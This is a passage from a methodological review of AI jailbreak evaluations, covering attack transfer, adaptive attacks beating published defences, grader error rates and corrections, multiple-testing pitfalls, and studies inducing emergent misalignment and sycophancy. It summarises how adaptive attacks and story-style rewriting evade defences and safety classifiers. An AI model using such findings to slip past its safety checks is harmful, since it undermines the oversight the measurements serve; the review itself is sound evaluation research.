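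Suppose an original model and its fine-tuned copy are equally easy to attack. An attack tuned on either model succeeds on 60% of requests to that model, but on only 20% when the same prompts are reused on the other. A team that tunes its attack on the original will measure 60% for the original and 20% for the copy, and conclude that fine-tuning made the model safer. If the team had tuned its attack on the copy, it would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model less safe.

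*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports the assumption that attacks work best on models similar to the one they were developed on. Across 380 pairs from 20 open models, a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models represented text more similarly. A model's similarity to the one used to tune the attacks is therefore a potential confounder. Training data that changes a model a lot may seem protective only because attack prompts tuned on the original model no longer work as well.

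Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The team followed each defence's original test procedure and warns that its figures are not necessarily comparable between defences.

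The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller in some other studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the highest attack success rate for each of several defences. This average rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones on a Qwen model, and by 11.5 points on a Llama model. For some of the defences that looked strongest under fixed attacks, the rate reached 50% under adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, which the team had selected as vulnerable, so rates over all cases would probably be lower.

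Fixed attacks can also miss changes between versions of a model. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the overall attack success rate (ASR) fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% after a minor update. Over the same update, the ASR of one-message persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Attacks that only disguised the wording of the request never succeeded more than 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. A team that used only these attacks would have had little chance of noticing the update's effect.

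In the example of the original and its copy, tuning a separate attack on each model would have given 60% for both and avoided the false conclusion. But the comparison is then fair only if each model gets equal effort, which is hard to ensure. Two attacks that get the same number of answers from the target can use very different amounts of computing, and a human attacker may know one model better. Where adaptive attacks need too many resources, an easier check is to tune one fixed attack on each model and test both attacks on both models. If each model looks worse under the attack tuned on it, the result reflects the tuning more than the training.

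### Do standard suites solve the problem?

Many researchers would reply that a shared test suite, though imperfect, at least makes results comparable. If every team invents its own tests, nobody can tell whether two studies disagree about the effects of training or only differ in how they measured them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that differences in implementation make evaluations of language models hard to compare. It considers adaptive attacks crucial, but expects that many researchers will lack the computing resources or incentive to test other teams' defences with them. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, adds that defenders have no automatic way to search for strong adaptive attacks.

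There is a good argument for comparing models within one test suite. If a team fine-tunes two copies of a model on different data and tests both with the same requests, attacks, number of tries and grader, the two attack success rates (ASRs) measure the same quantity. The team can then say which dataset led to a higher ASR on that suite. Other teams can repeat the test on other models, which they could not do with a private collection of attacks and an undocumented grader.

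But the suite has to stay the same for results to be comparable. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.6 in the new one. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading this drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed. Among the three smaller models in the new version, the gap was still about 21 points.

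Even a single suite can measure different things in different models. Three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the grader couldn't read, and the results don't show which. A developer can also train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. The MLCommons team keeps its attacks secret, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test, but a model could still learn to recognise common types of attack.

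Results on a standard suite of attacks can support the claim that some property of the training data raises the attack success rate on that suite. To support the broader claim that the property makes models less safe, researchers need to find the same result with other types of attack, including attacks tuned on each model. They should report the success rate for each type separately, so that readers who expect different attackers can apply their own weights.

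One alternative, used by the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Its tests found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a minimum cost for those two. Other ways of calculating the cost changed the figures but not the ranking. This measure accounts for the attacker's effort, but it still depends on the search method and the threshold. For example, a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests in every area would not count as universal.

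## Errors made by graders

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes. In a study of training data, the grader scores answers from models that the team deliberately made different, so its mistakes can also differ between models.

### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader is the keyword rule, which flags any answer without a stock refusal phrase. It needs almost no computing and always grades the same answer the same way.

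A trained classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled examples to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard is one, and HarmBench comes with another.

A prompted model is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. Some instructions ask for a single verdict, while others break the task into parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders and got the best results from two that break the task into parts, StrongREJECT and JADES. StrongREJECT first checks whether the answer is a refusal and then scores how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. A team can write its own definition of harm into the instructions, but the grader may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and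 colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition differed from their built-in notion of safety.

People are slow and expensive, so teams mostly use them to check the other three kinds.

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) measured both on 300 answers, treating the majority vote of three experts as correct.

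| Grader | Kind | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | keyword rule | 90.9% | 64.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | trained classifier | 87.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama Guard | trained classifier | 39.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | trained classifier | 89.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 | prompted model | 90.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | prompted model | 94.5% | 11.6% |

The keyword rule flagged almost two thirds of the harmless answers, which helps explain how an attack could rank first under keyword matching and last under a rubric. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar gap on 100 other answers, with false-positive rates of 53.2% for a keyword rule and 4.8% for GPT-4.

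### From error rates to a wrong ASR

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 requests, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The grader flags 180 of the 200 harmful answers and 80 of the 800 harmless ones, so the team reports an ASR of 26% instead of 20%. In general,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

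Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, the formula gives (26 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. They also show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With a false-positive rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 90%, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. Fairly safe models tend to look less safe than they are, because most of their answers are harmless and the grader can wrongly flag any of them.

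If the grader makes the same errors on two models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed difference = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true difference.

The factor in brackets is below 1 for any imperfect grader, so a grader with the same error rates on both models shrinks the measured difference between them. True rates of 20% and 40% become 26% and 42% with the grader above. With the keyword rule in the table, they become 70% and 75%, a difference that a small study could easily miss. The less safe model still comes out as less safe, though, as long as sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate.

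### Errors that differ between models

Differential grader error gives no such guarantee. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 10% of requests, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its false-positive rate is 5% on the first model's answers and 20% on the second's, perhaps because the second model writes in an unusual style. The observed rates are then

0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% and 0.9 × 10% + 0.20 × 90% = 27%.

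The study reports that the second model's training doubled its ASR, but the training only changed how well the grader could read its answers. More requests or more training runs would make the false difference look more certain.

A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still produce different observed rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% for both models and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The grader's sensitivity is 76% and its false-positive rate 16% on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite an earlier team's finding that two different graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made such mistakes on other models.

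*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compares two graders with human labels on answers from five models. It reports the false-positive rates, and the other columns can be calculated from its agreement statistics, which are consistent with a sample of 149 answers per model.

| Model that answered | Harmful, according to people | Llama Guard: sensitivity | Llama Guard: false positives | GPT grader: sensitivity | GPT grader: false positives |
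|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, distilled, 7B | 90% | 81% | 60% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 81% | 56% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 76% | 18% | 89% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93% | 78% | 0% | 92% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 91% | 2% | 26% | 2% |

In this sample, the GPT grader's labels gave an ASR of 3% for the DeepSeek model and 87% for GPT-4.1 mini, while human labels gave 90% and 93%. The exact figures are uncertain because each false-positive rate rests on only 9 to 45 harmless answers and the sample may not be typical. In the full benchmark, the GPT grader flagged 27% of the DeepSeek model's answers, compared with 3% in this sample. But sampling error can't explain a sensitivity that ranges from 4% to 92%.

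In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style on graders. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and used a language model to rewrite each one as a list of bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed which answers were harmful. But HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories, up from 12%. Another classifier, ShieldGemma, missed 70%, up from 50%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but flagged slightly more of the harmless answers.

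Grader errors could easily produce a false finding about training data. Suppose a team fine-tunes one copy of a model on plain answers and another on stories, and both copies then give harmful answers to 40% of requests. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for HarmBench's classifier, the measured attack success rate would be 48% for the copy trained on plain answers and 34% for the copy trained on stories. The team would wrongly conclude that training on stories makes models safer.

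Bullet points, on the other hand, slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers. With HarmBench's classifier, they would lower the observed ASR in this example to 44%. This result doesn't support the suspicion that grading errors explain why fine-tuning on lists seemed to weaken refusals in He and colleagues' study, although that study used a different grader.

The wording of a prompted grader's instructions can change some models' measured rates of harmful answers more than others'. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of one grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to the same answers from six models. The share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 tied at 3.9% under one version, but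 under another Kimi's rate was 17.7% and GPT-4.1's was 5.2%. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set, and no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was right.

### How repeated tries magnify false positives

Extra tries can also widen a false gap between models, because they give a grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose two models never give a harmful answer, and each request gets 100 tries. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of the first model's answers, that model's ASR is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it wrongly flags only 0.5% of the second model's answers, that model's ASR is about 39%. A 1.5-point difference in the grader's error rate therefore produces a difference of about 47 points in ASR.

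These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. In practice they probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the inflation smaller.

Some attacks make this worse by using a grader to choose which answer to submit or to guide the search for a better prompt. The search may then find answers that the grader wrongly flags as harmful rather than answers that are harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), an attack based on repeated sampling had the highest ASR of all the methods. The same attack had the lowest after each ASR was multiplied by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

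### Close to chance on the hard cases

Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels to test how well graders judge the answers that attacks produce. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled only the answers that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged, rating them from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The labels reflect whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

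By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also reports that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts.)

The team then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper reports two figures for the graders' average accuracy, 57% and 53%. Accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of request, and these factors interacted. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

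A different threshold would not have helped much. One grader, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer from the Llama model higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining several graders didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

These graders' near-chance accuracy applies only to hard cases. The screening removed plain refusals, which any grader gets right, and kept answers that had already misled one grader or come close to real harm. Suppose a grader recognises all 900 plain refusals in a set of 1,000 answers and is right on 57% of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is about 96%, but only the 100 hard answers can raise an ASR. Because of the screening, the study also provides little evidence about harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed.

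As a remedy, Schwinn and colleagues propose ReliableBench, a subset of 41 requests on which graders performed best. Graders averaged 70% accuracy on it, which still leaves many errors. Accuracy on new answers would probably be somewhat lower, because the team chose the requests using the same labels it used to measure the improvement. The subset also changes what the ASR measures. If training data mainly affects harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda, a test limited to easily graded requests could miss the effect. The team also suggests counting a request as a success only after collecting several flagged answers to it, which keeps the original requests.

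### Lost capability that looks like lost safety

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers so much that a safety grader has nothing sensible to grade. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* when they measured both the models' safety and their performance on the new task.

The team fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models for five passes through the data (epochs) on five harmless datasets, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with four combinations of settings. Two of the datasets have very short answers. ARC's multiple-choice science questions are answered with a single letter, and BoolQ's reading questions are answered with "True" or "False". The team then gave every model 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and graded the answers with Llama Guard 3.

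Many models trained on the short answers gave the same kind of reply to every prompt. Llama Guard marked some of these replies as unsafe, although they wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. They included a Llama model's reply of "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying the evidence of a murder, and many single-letter replies from a Qwen model. Llama Guard's developers had presumably trained it on ordinary answers, so its labels for single letters were unreliable.

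The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe. For each dataset, it uses the version of the model that performed best on the new task.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
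| Multiple choice (ARC) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True or false (BoolQ) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The ARC models' answers to these requests were largely incoherent, so the last column alone could mislead a reader into thinking that multiple-choice data makes a model five times as unsafe as mathematics does. The team detected incoherent answers using perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Across the versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama Guard rated a larger share of answers unsafe as perplexity rose.

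A more suitable grader would correctly mark a lone "C" as harmless, but this would not show that the model had kept its refusals. A model that can only reply with letters can't give harmful instructions, whether or not it would refuse. The low rate for Qwen3-4B after true-or-false training may have a similar explanation, since the rates for both short-answer datasets swung widely from epoch to epoch in the Qwen models.

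This mistake can also make defences look more effective than they are. SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning, cut the unsafe rate of the ARC-trained Qwen3-4B from 48.7% to between 4.5% and 5.8%. The team observed that SafeLoRA also reduced incoherence, at least in the Llama models, so some of that drop may come from more coherent answers rather than more refusals.

Safety also generally fell in the first and second epochs of training and then often recovered. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models had about the same unsafe rate as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B had a lower one. Only the smallest Llama ended up less safe on average. A study that stops after one epoch could therefore report a loss of safety that four more epochs would have largely reversed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know what causes the recovery.

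The recovery also depends partly on how one measures safety. The team graded the models fine-tuned on Alpaca a second time, using a classifier that checks whether a model complied with the request rather than whether its answer was harmful. For the smallest Llama, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. The two graders measure different things, so both could be right. The choice of requests also mattered. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another.

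The experiment covers only small models, English text and low-rank updates, and the reported spread is across different settings rather than repeated seeds. These limits don't weaken the finding about incoherence, since a few examples are enough to show that the grader can make this mistake. The team recommends reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Another option is to put the harmful requests into the format the model was trained on, such as multiple choice, which would be closer to how people will use it.

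### Agreement with people on ordinary answers

There is good evidence that the best automated graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports that two experts gave the same label to 93.4% of 700 answers, while GPT-4o agreed with one expert on 92.5% and with the other on 88.5%. In Mu's comparison, JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers in one dataset and 95.2% in another, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The second dataset contained no outright refusals, so they can't explain the high score.

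This evidence justifies using a good grader to measure large effects. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 100 Alpaca examples raised a model's attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. If the true rate had stayed near 6%, the grader would have had to mark about 74% of the fine-tuned model's harmless answers as harmful, and a team would notice that by reading a handful of them.

Graders' verdicts are much weaker evidence for smaller effects. Even with a false-positive rate of only 3.9%, about two thirds of the answers a grader flags will be false positives if the model's true ASR is 2%. When harmful answers are rare, a grader can also have high accuracy even though many of the answers it flags are harmless. In Mu's second dataset, the single-verdict grader from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were harmless.

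The larger gap in this defence is that an overall agreement rate can't show whether the grader's errors differ between models. Mu's second dataset contains answers from only one model. The first covers four, but Mu reports accuracy only for all four combined. Neither dataset contains answers from a model fine-tuned on stories or single letters, so they don't show how the grader handles the answers that matter in a study of training data.

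### Human labels from each model

A training study needs human labels for a sample of answers from every model or training dataset it compares. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. The sample should include answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because labelling only flagged answers gives the grader's precision but not its sensitivity. The team can then report the grader's false positive and false negative rates separately for each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

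Applying a correction based on one model's labelled answers to every model saves work but can do more harm than good. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with a grader that marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The same mathematics applies when a grader marks answers as harmful or harmless. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers.

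| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Separate labels, method called PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The correction formula divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma, so it greatly magnified small errors in the estimates. PPI++ avoids that division by starting from the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample. It then adjusts that share by the difference between the grader's average on all answers and its average on the labelled ones, and gives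 this adjustment less weight when the grader is worse. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the grader is this poor, rather than picking the most favourable method.

Even with a good automated grader, a team still needs many human labels. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, both models' true rates are near 30%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the separate correction needs about 1,000 human labels per model, even with unlimited graded answers and no variation between training runs. PPI++ needs about 500. Without an automated grader, the team would need about 1,300.

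## Many tests and flexible analysis

A team that tests many properties and reports whichever ones look significant can report false findings even if its labels are accurate. At a threshold of 0.05, a property with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. If a team runs m independent tests of such properties, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^m. This is 49% for 13 tests, the number of dataset features that Pandey and colleagues measured, and 96% for 65, the number of tests that Wang and colleagues corrected for. With 65 tests, the expected number of false findings is about three (65 × 0.05).

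Real tests are usually correlated. For example, datasets with long answers also tend to have a larger vocabulary. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false findings, but they tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is lower than if the tests were independent.

### Two corrections, step by step

Suppose a team tests whether six properties of fine-tuning data predict the attack success rate (ASR), and gets these invented p-values.

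| Place | Property | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of lists | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | Answer length | 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | Politeness | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | Vocabulary | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | Spelling errors | 0.21 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | Share of questions | 0.64 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.05 ÷ 6 is 0.0083, so only the share of lists remains significant. If none of the six properties has an effect, each has a 0.83% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes, called the family-wise error rate, is then at most 6 × 0.83%, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

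The Benjamini-Hochberg correction accepts some false findings as long as they are a small share of the total. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th one a limit of i × 0.05 ÷ 6. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that one and all smaller ones significant. In the table this is the p-value for vocabulary, so the first four properties pass. Answer length passes even though its p-value of 0.018 is above its own limit, because a larger p-value is within its limit.

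This procedure keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among results declared significant, at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. It can't show which findings are false.

Neither correction fixes confounding or pseudoreplication. If mathematics datasets tend to contain numbered steps, a large enough study will find a p-value for numbered steps that is tiny enough to pass any correction, even if the numbering has no effect. Similarly, thousands of answers from two models can give a tiny p-value for a difference that comes only from the models' random seeds. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a safety study of AI agents, applied a Bonferroni correction to 18 planned comparisons, and 16 passed. But its tests pooled repeated runs of the same configurations, which made the standard errors too small. When the tests were redone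 with one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 remained significant. Some of that loss may come from having less data.

### Which tests count

Suppose the same team had also tested 14 other properties, all with p-values above 0.3, and left them out of the paper. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0025 and nothing passes. Nothing passes under Benjamini-Hochberg either, because its first four limits now range from 0.0025 to 0.01. The data on lists are the same as before, and only the family, the set of tests that the team corrects for together, has changed.

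Adding tests can also make a weak result significant. Suppose the smallest of six p-values is 0.03 and the other five are above 0.05, so none passes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. If the team adds 14 tests of effects known to be real, the 0.03 ranks 15th of 20, where the limit is 0.0375, and passes.

Published studies differ in which tests they group into one family. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which tries to stop models from telling users what they want to hear, treats all 166 of its tests as one family, and 77 pass, with p-values up to 0.0228 against a limit of 0.0232. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of models' preferences, makes a separate family for each model. That is reasonable for a claim about one model. But if 20 models had no real effects, each family would have up to a 5% chance of a false finding, and the chance that at least one model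 seemed to show an effect could reach 64%. A claim that some models show the effect therefore needs one family for all of them.

### Uncounted choices

Flexible analysis can produce a spurious finding even when a paper reports only one test. Suppose a team has three seeds, five checkpoints per run, two graders, three possible thresholds for a harmful answer, four attacks and ten categories of request. It could calculate the difference between two datasets in 3,600 ways. If the team chooses a grader or a category after seeing some results, the p-value is no longer valid, even if the team tried only a few of these combinations and didn't intend to mislead anyone.

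In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers from fine-tuned models in several ways. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

The largest study of this flexibility comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts much as safety researchers use them to grade answers. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant result. A researcher who picked a reasonable combination in good faith would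 reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models, more often by missing a real effect than by finding one that doesn't exist. Errors were most common when p was close to 0.05.

Reporting only the best of several seeds inflates a score by a predictable amount. The highest of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In Fraser and colleagues' noisiest case, where the standard deviation was 4 points, reporting the best of five runs would add about 4.7 points without any real improvement. If a team compares its best of five runs with a single run of an equally good baseline, its own method will score higher five times out of six.

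*Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a case in which the seed determined whether a training method showed a net gain or a net loss. It tested methods that train models on their own answers, and counted the problems each model became able to solve and those it could no longer solve. On the same 175 problems, a method based on majority votes gained 20 and lost 11 with one seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with another, and gained 18 and lost 24 with a third.

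Outsiders can't correct for model variants they don't know were tested. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 models on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Even when the number of variants is known, a Bonferroni correction is too strict for models that resemble each other. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores correlate, which only the developer could measure.

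### Baselines for searches inside a model

Counting tests is even harder when researchers search a model's internal activity, because there are hundreds of thousands of places to look. Instead of counting, they can run the same search where there is nothing to find and see what turns up.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests found areas that seemed to respond to emotion. In a language model with random weights, the paper similarly finds activity that correlates with whether a film review is positive. Those correlations are weak, and a correction would probably remove them. But a simple classifier trained on the random model's activity also predicts sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple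 tests does not remove that result, because even random weights pass on some information about the words. Researchers who want to know what a model learned should therefore compare the trained model with a random one rather than with chance.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a different baseline when looking for the internal features that cause emergent misalignment. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activity into at least 131,000 features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme.

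The team fine-tuned four models on subtly bad medical, legal and security advice, and separate copies on good advice. For each field, it listed the 200 features whose activity increased most in the misaligned copy compared with the aligned one. It then read descriptions of these features and picked 25 to 39 per model that sounded relevant, such as villainous declarations or sarcasm. Finally, it added each feature to the activity of a well-behaved model at several strengths. A feature's score was the highest share of misaligned answers at any strength where at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

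With 126 features tested at several strengths each, a few might score well by luck, or because any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave. So the team also tested 50 features per model, picked at random from the same lists.

| Model | Average score, selected features | Average score, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

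To check for luck, the team ran a permutation test stratified by model, which shuffles the labels "selected" and "random" only among features of the same model. Without this restriction, the selected features could look better just because more of them came from models that may be easier to disturb. The observed difference was 3.27 points (p < 0.001), so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Because the random features came from the same lists, the test shows that reading the descriptions helped beyond just picking features that had become more active. The selected features had one unfair advantage, since the team tried extra strengths on promising ones. Giving the random features a few more tries would probably have made little difference, because most of them never produced a misaligned answer at a usable strength.

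The more serious gap is that the paper gives no random-feature average for the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B. That model supplied the study's most striking result, a feature that made 62% of answers misaligned. The 3.27 points are exactly the average of the differences for the other three models, which suggests that the test excluded Gemma 3 27B.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but it did when another model first turned the texts into questions and answers, with up to 10.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers misaligned. The team repeated this with random documents as a baseline. Across four matched comparisons, 50 of 960 answers were misaligned with the selected documents and 45 of 1,920 with the random ones, which gives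 a p-value of 0.00007.

That p-value treats answers as independent, although each group of answers came from one fine-tuned model with a fixed seed. The paper warns about this. If each comparison is counted once, all four point the same way, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Filtering also seems to be a confounder. The team kept the 1,000 selected documents that scored highest for quality and misalignment, but apparently didn't filter the random documents this way. The extra misalignment could come from the filter rather than the features.

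### Writing the plan first

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the data, so that the results can't influence either. It works badly for studies of released models, because a researcher can run the whole experiment in private before registering it.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest naming a set of eligible future models and running the final test on the first one released afterwards. They tried 11 configurations (prompts and settings) on two tasks where the true effect was zero. The first task was to find AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. The second was to judge which of two days of food logs had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Configurations that produced a false effect on one model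 failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They then preregistered their own experiment, and six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

Much of the calorie result may be due to chance. The team counted 53% as a false effect, and with 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach at least 53% about 31% of the time. The protocol would still have stopped those false findings, because a new model is unlikely to repeat a chance result.

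A team studying training data can register its dataset, checkpoint, grader and attacks, then train with new seeds. This gives it models that did not exist when it wrote the plan, without waiting for a release. Checks by other teams seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers in a pilot for a larger preregistered review. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in substance. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

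### What strict correction costs

Strict correction for multiple tests can hide real dangers. Suppose an effect has an 80% chance of reaching significance in a single test. With a Bonferroni correction, that chance falls to about 46% for 13 tests and about 29% for 65. In safety research, a missed danger may be worse than a false alarm, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might go wrong.

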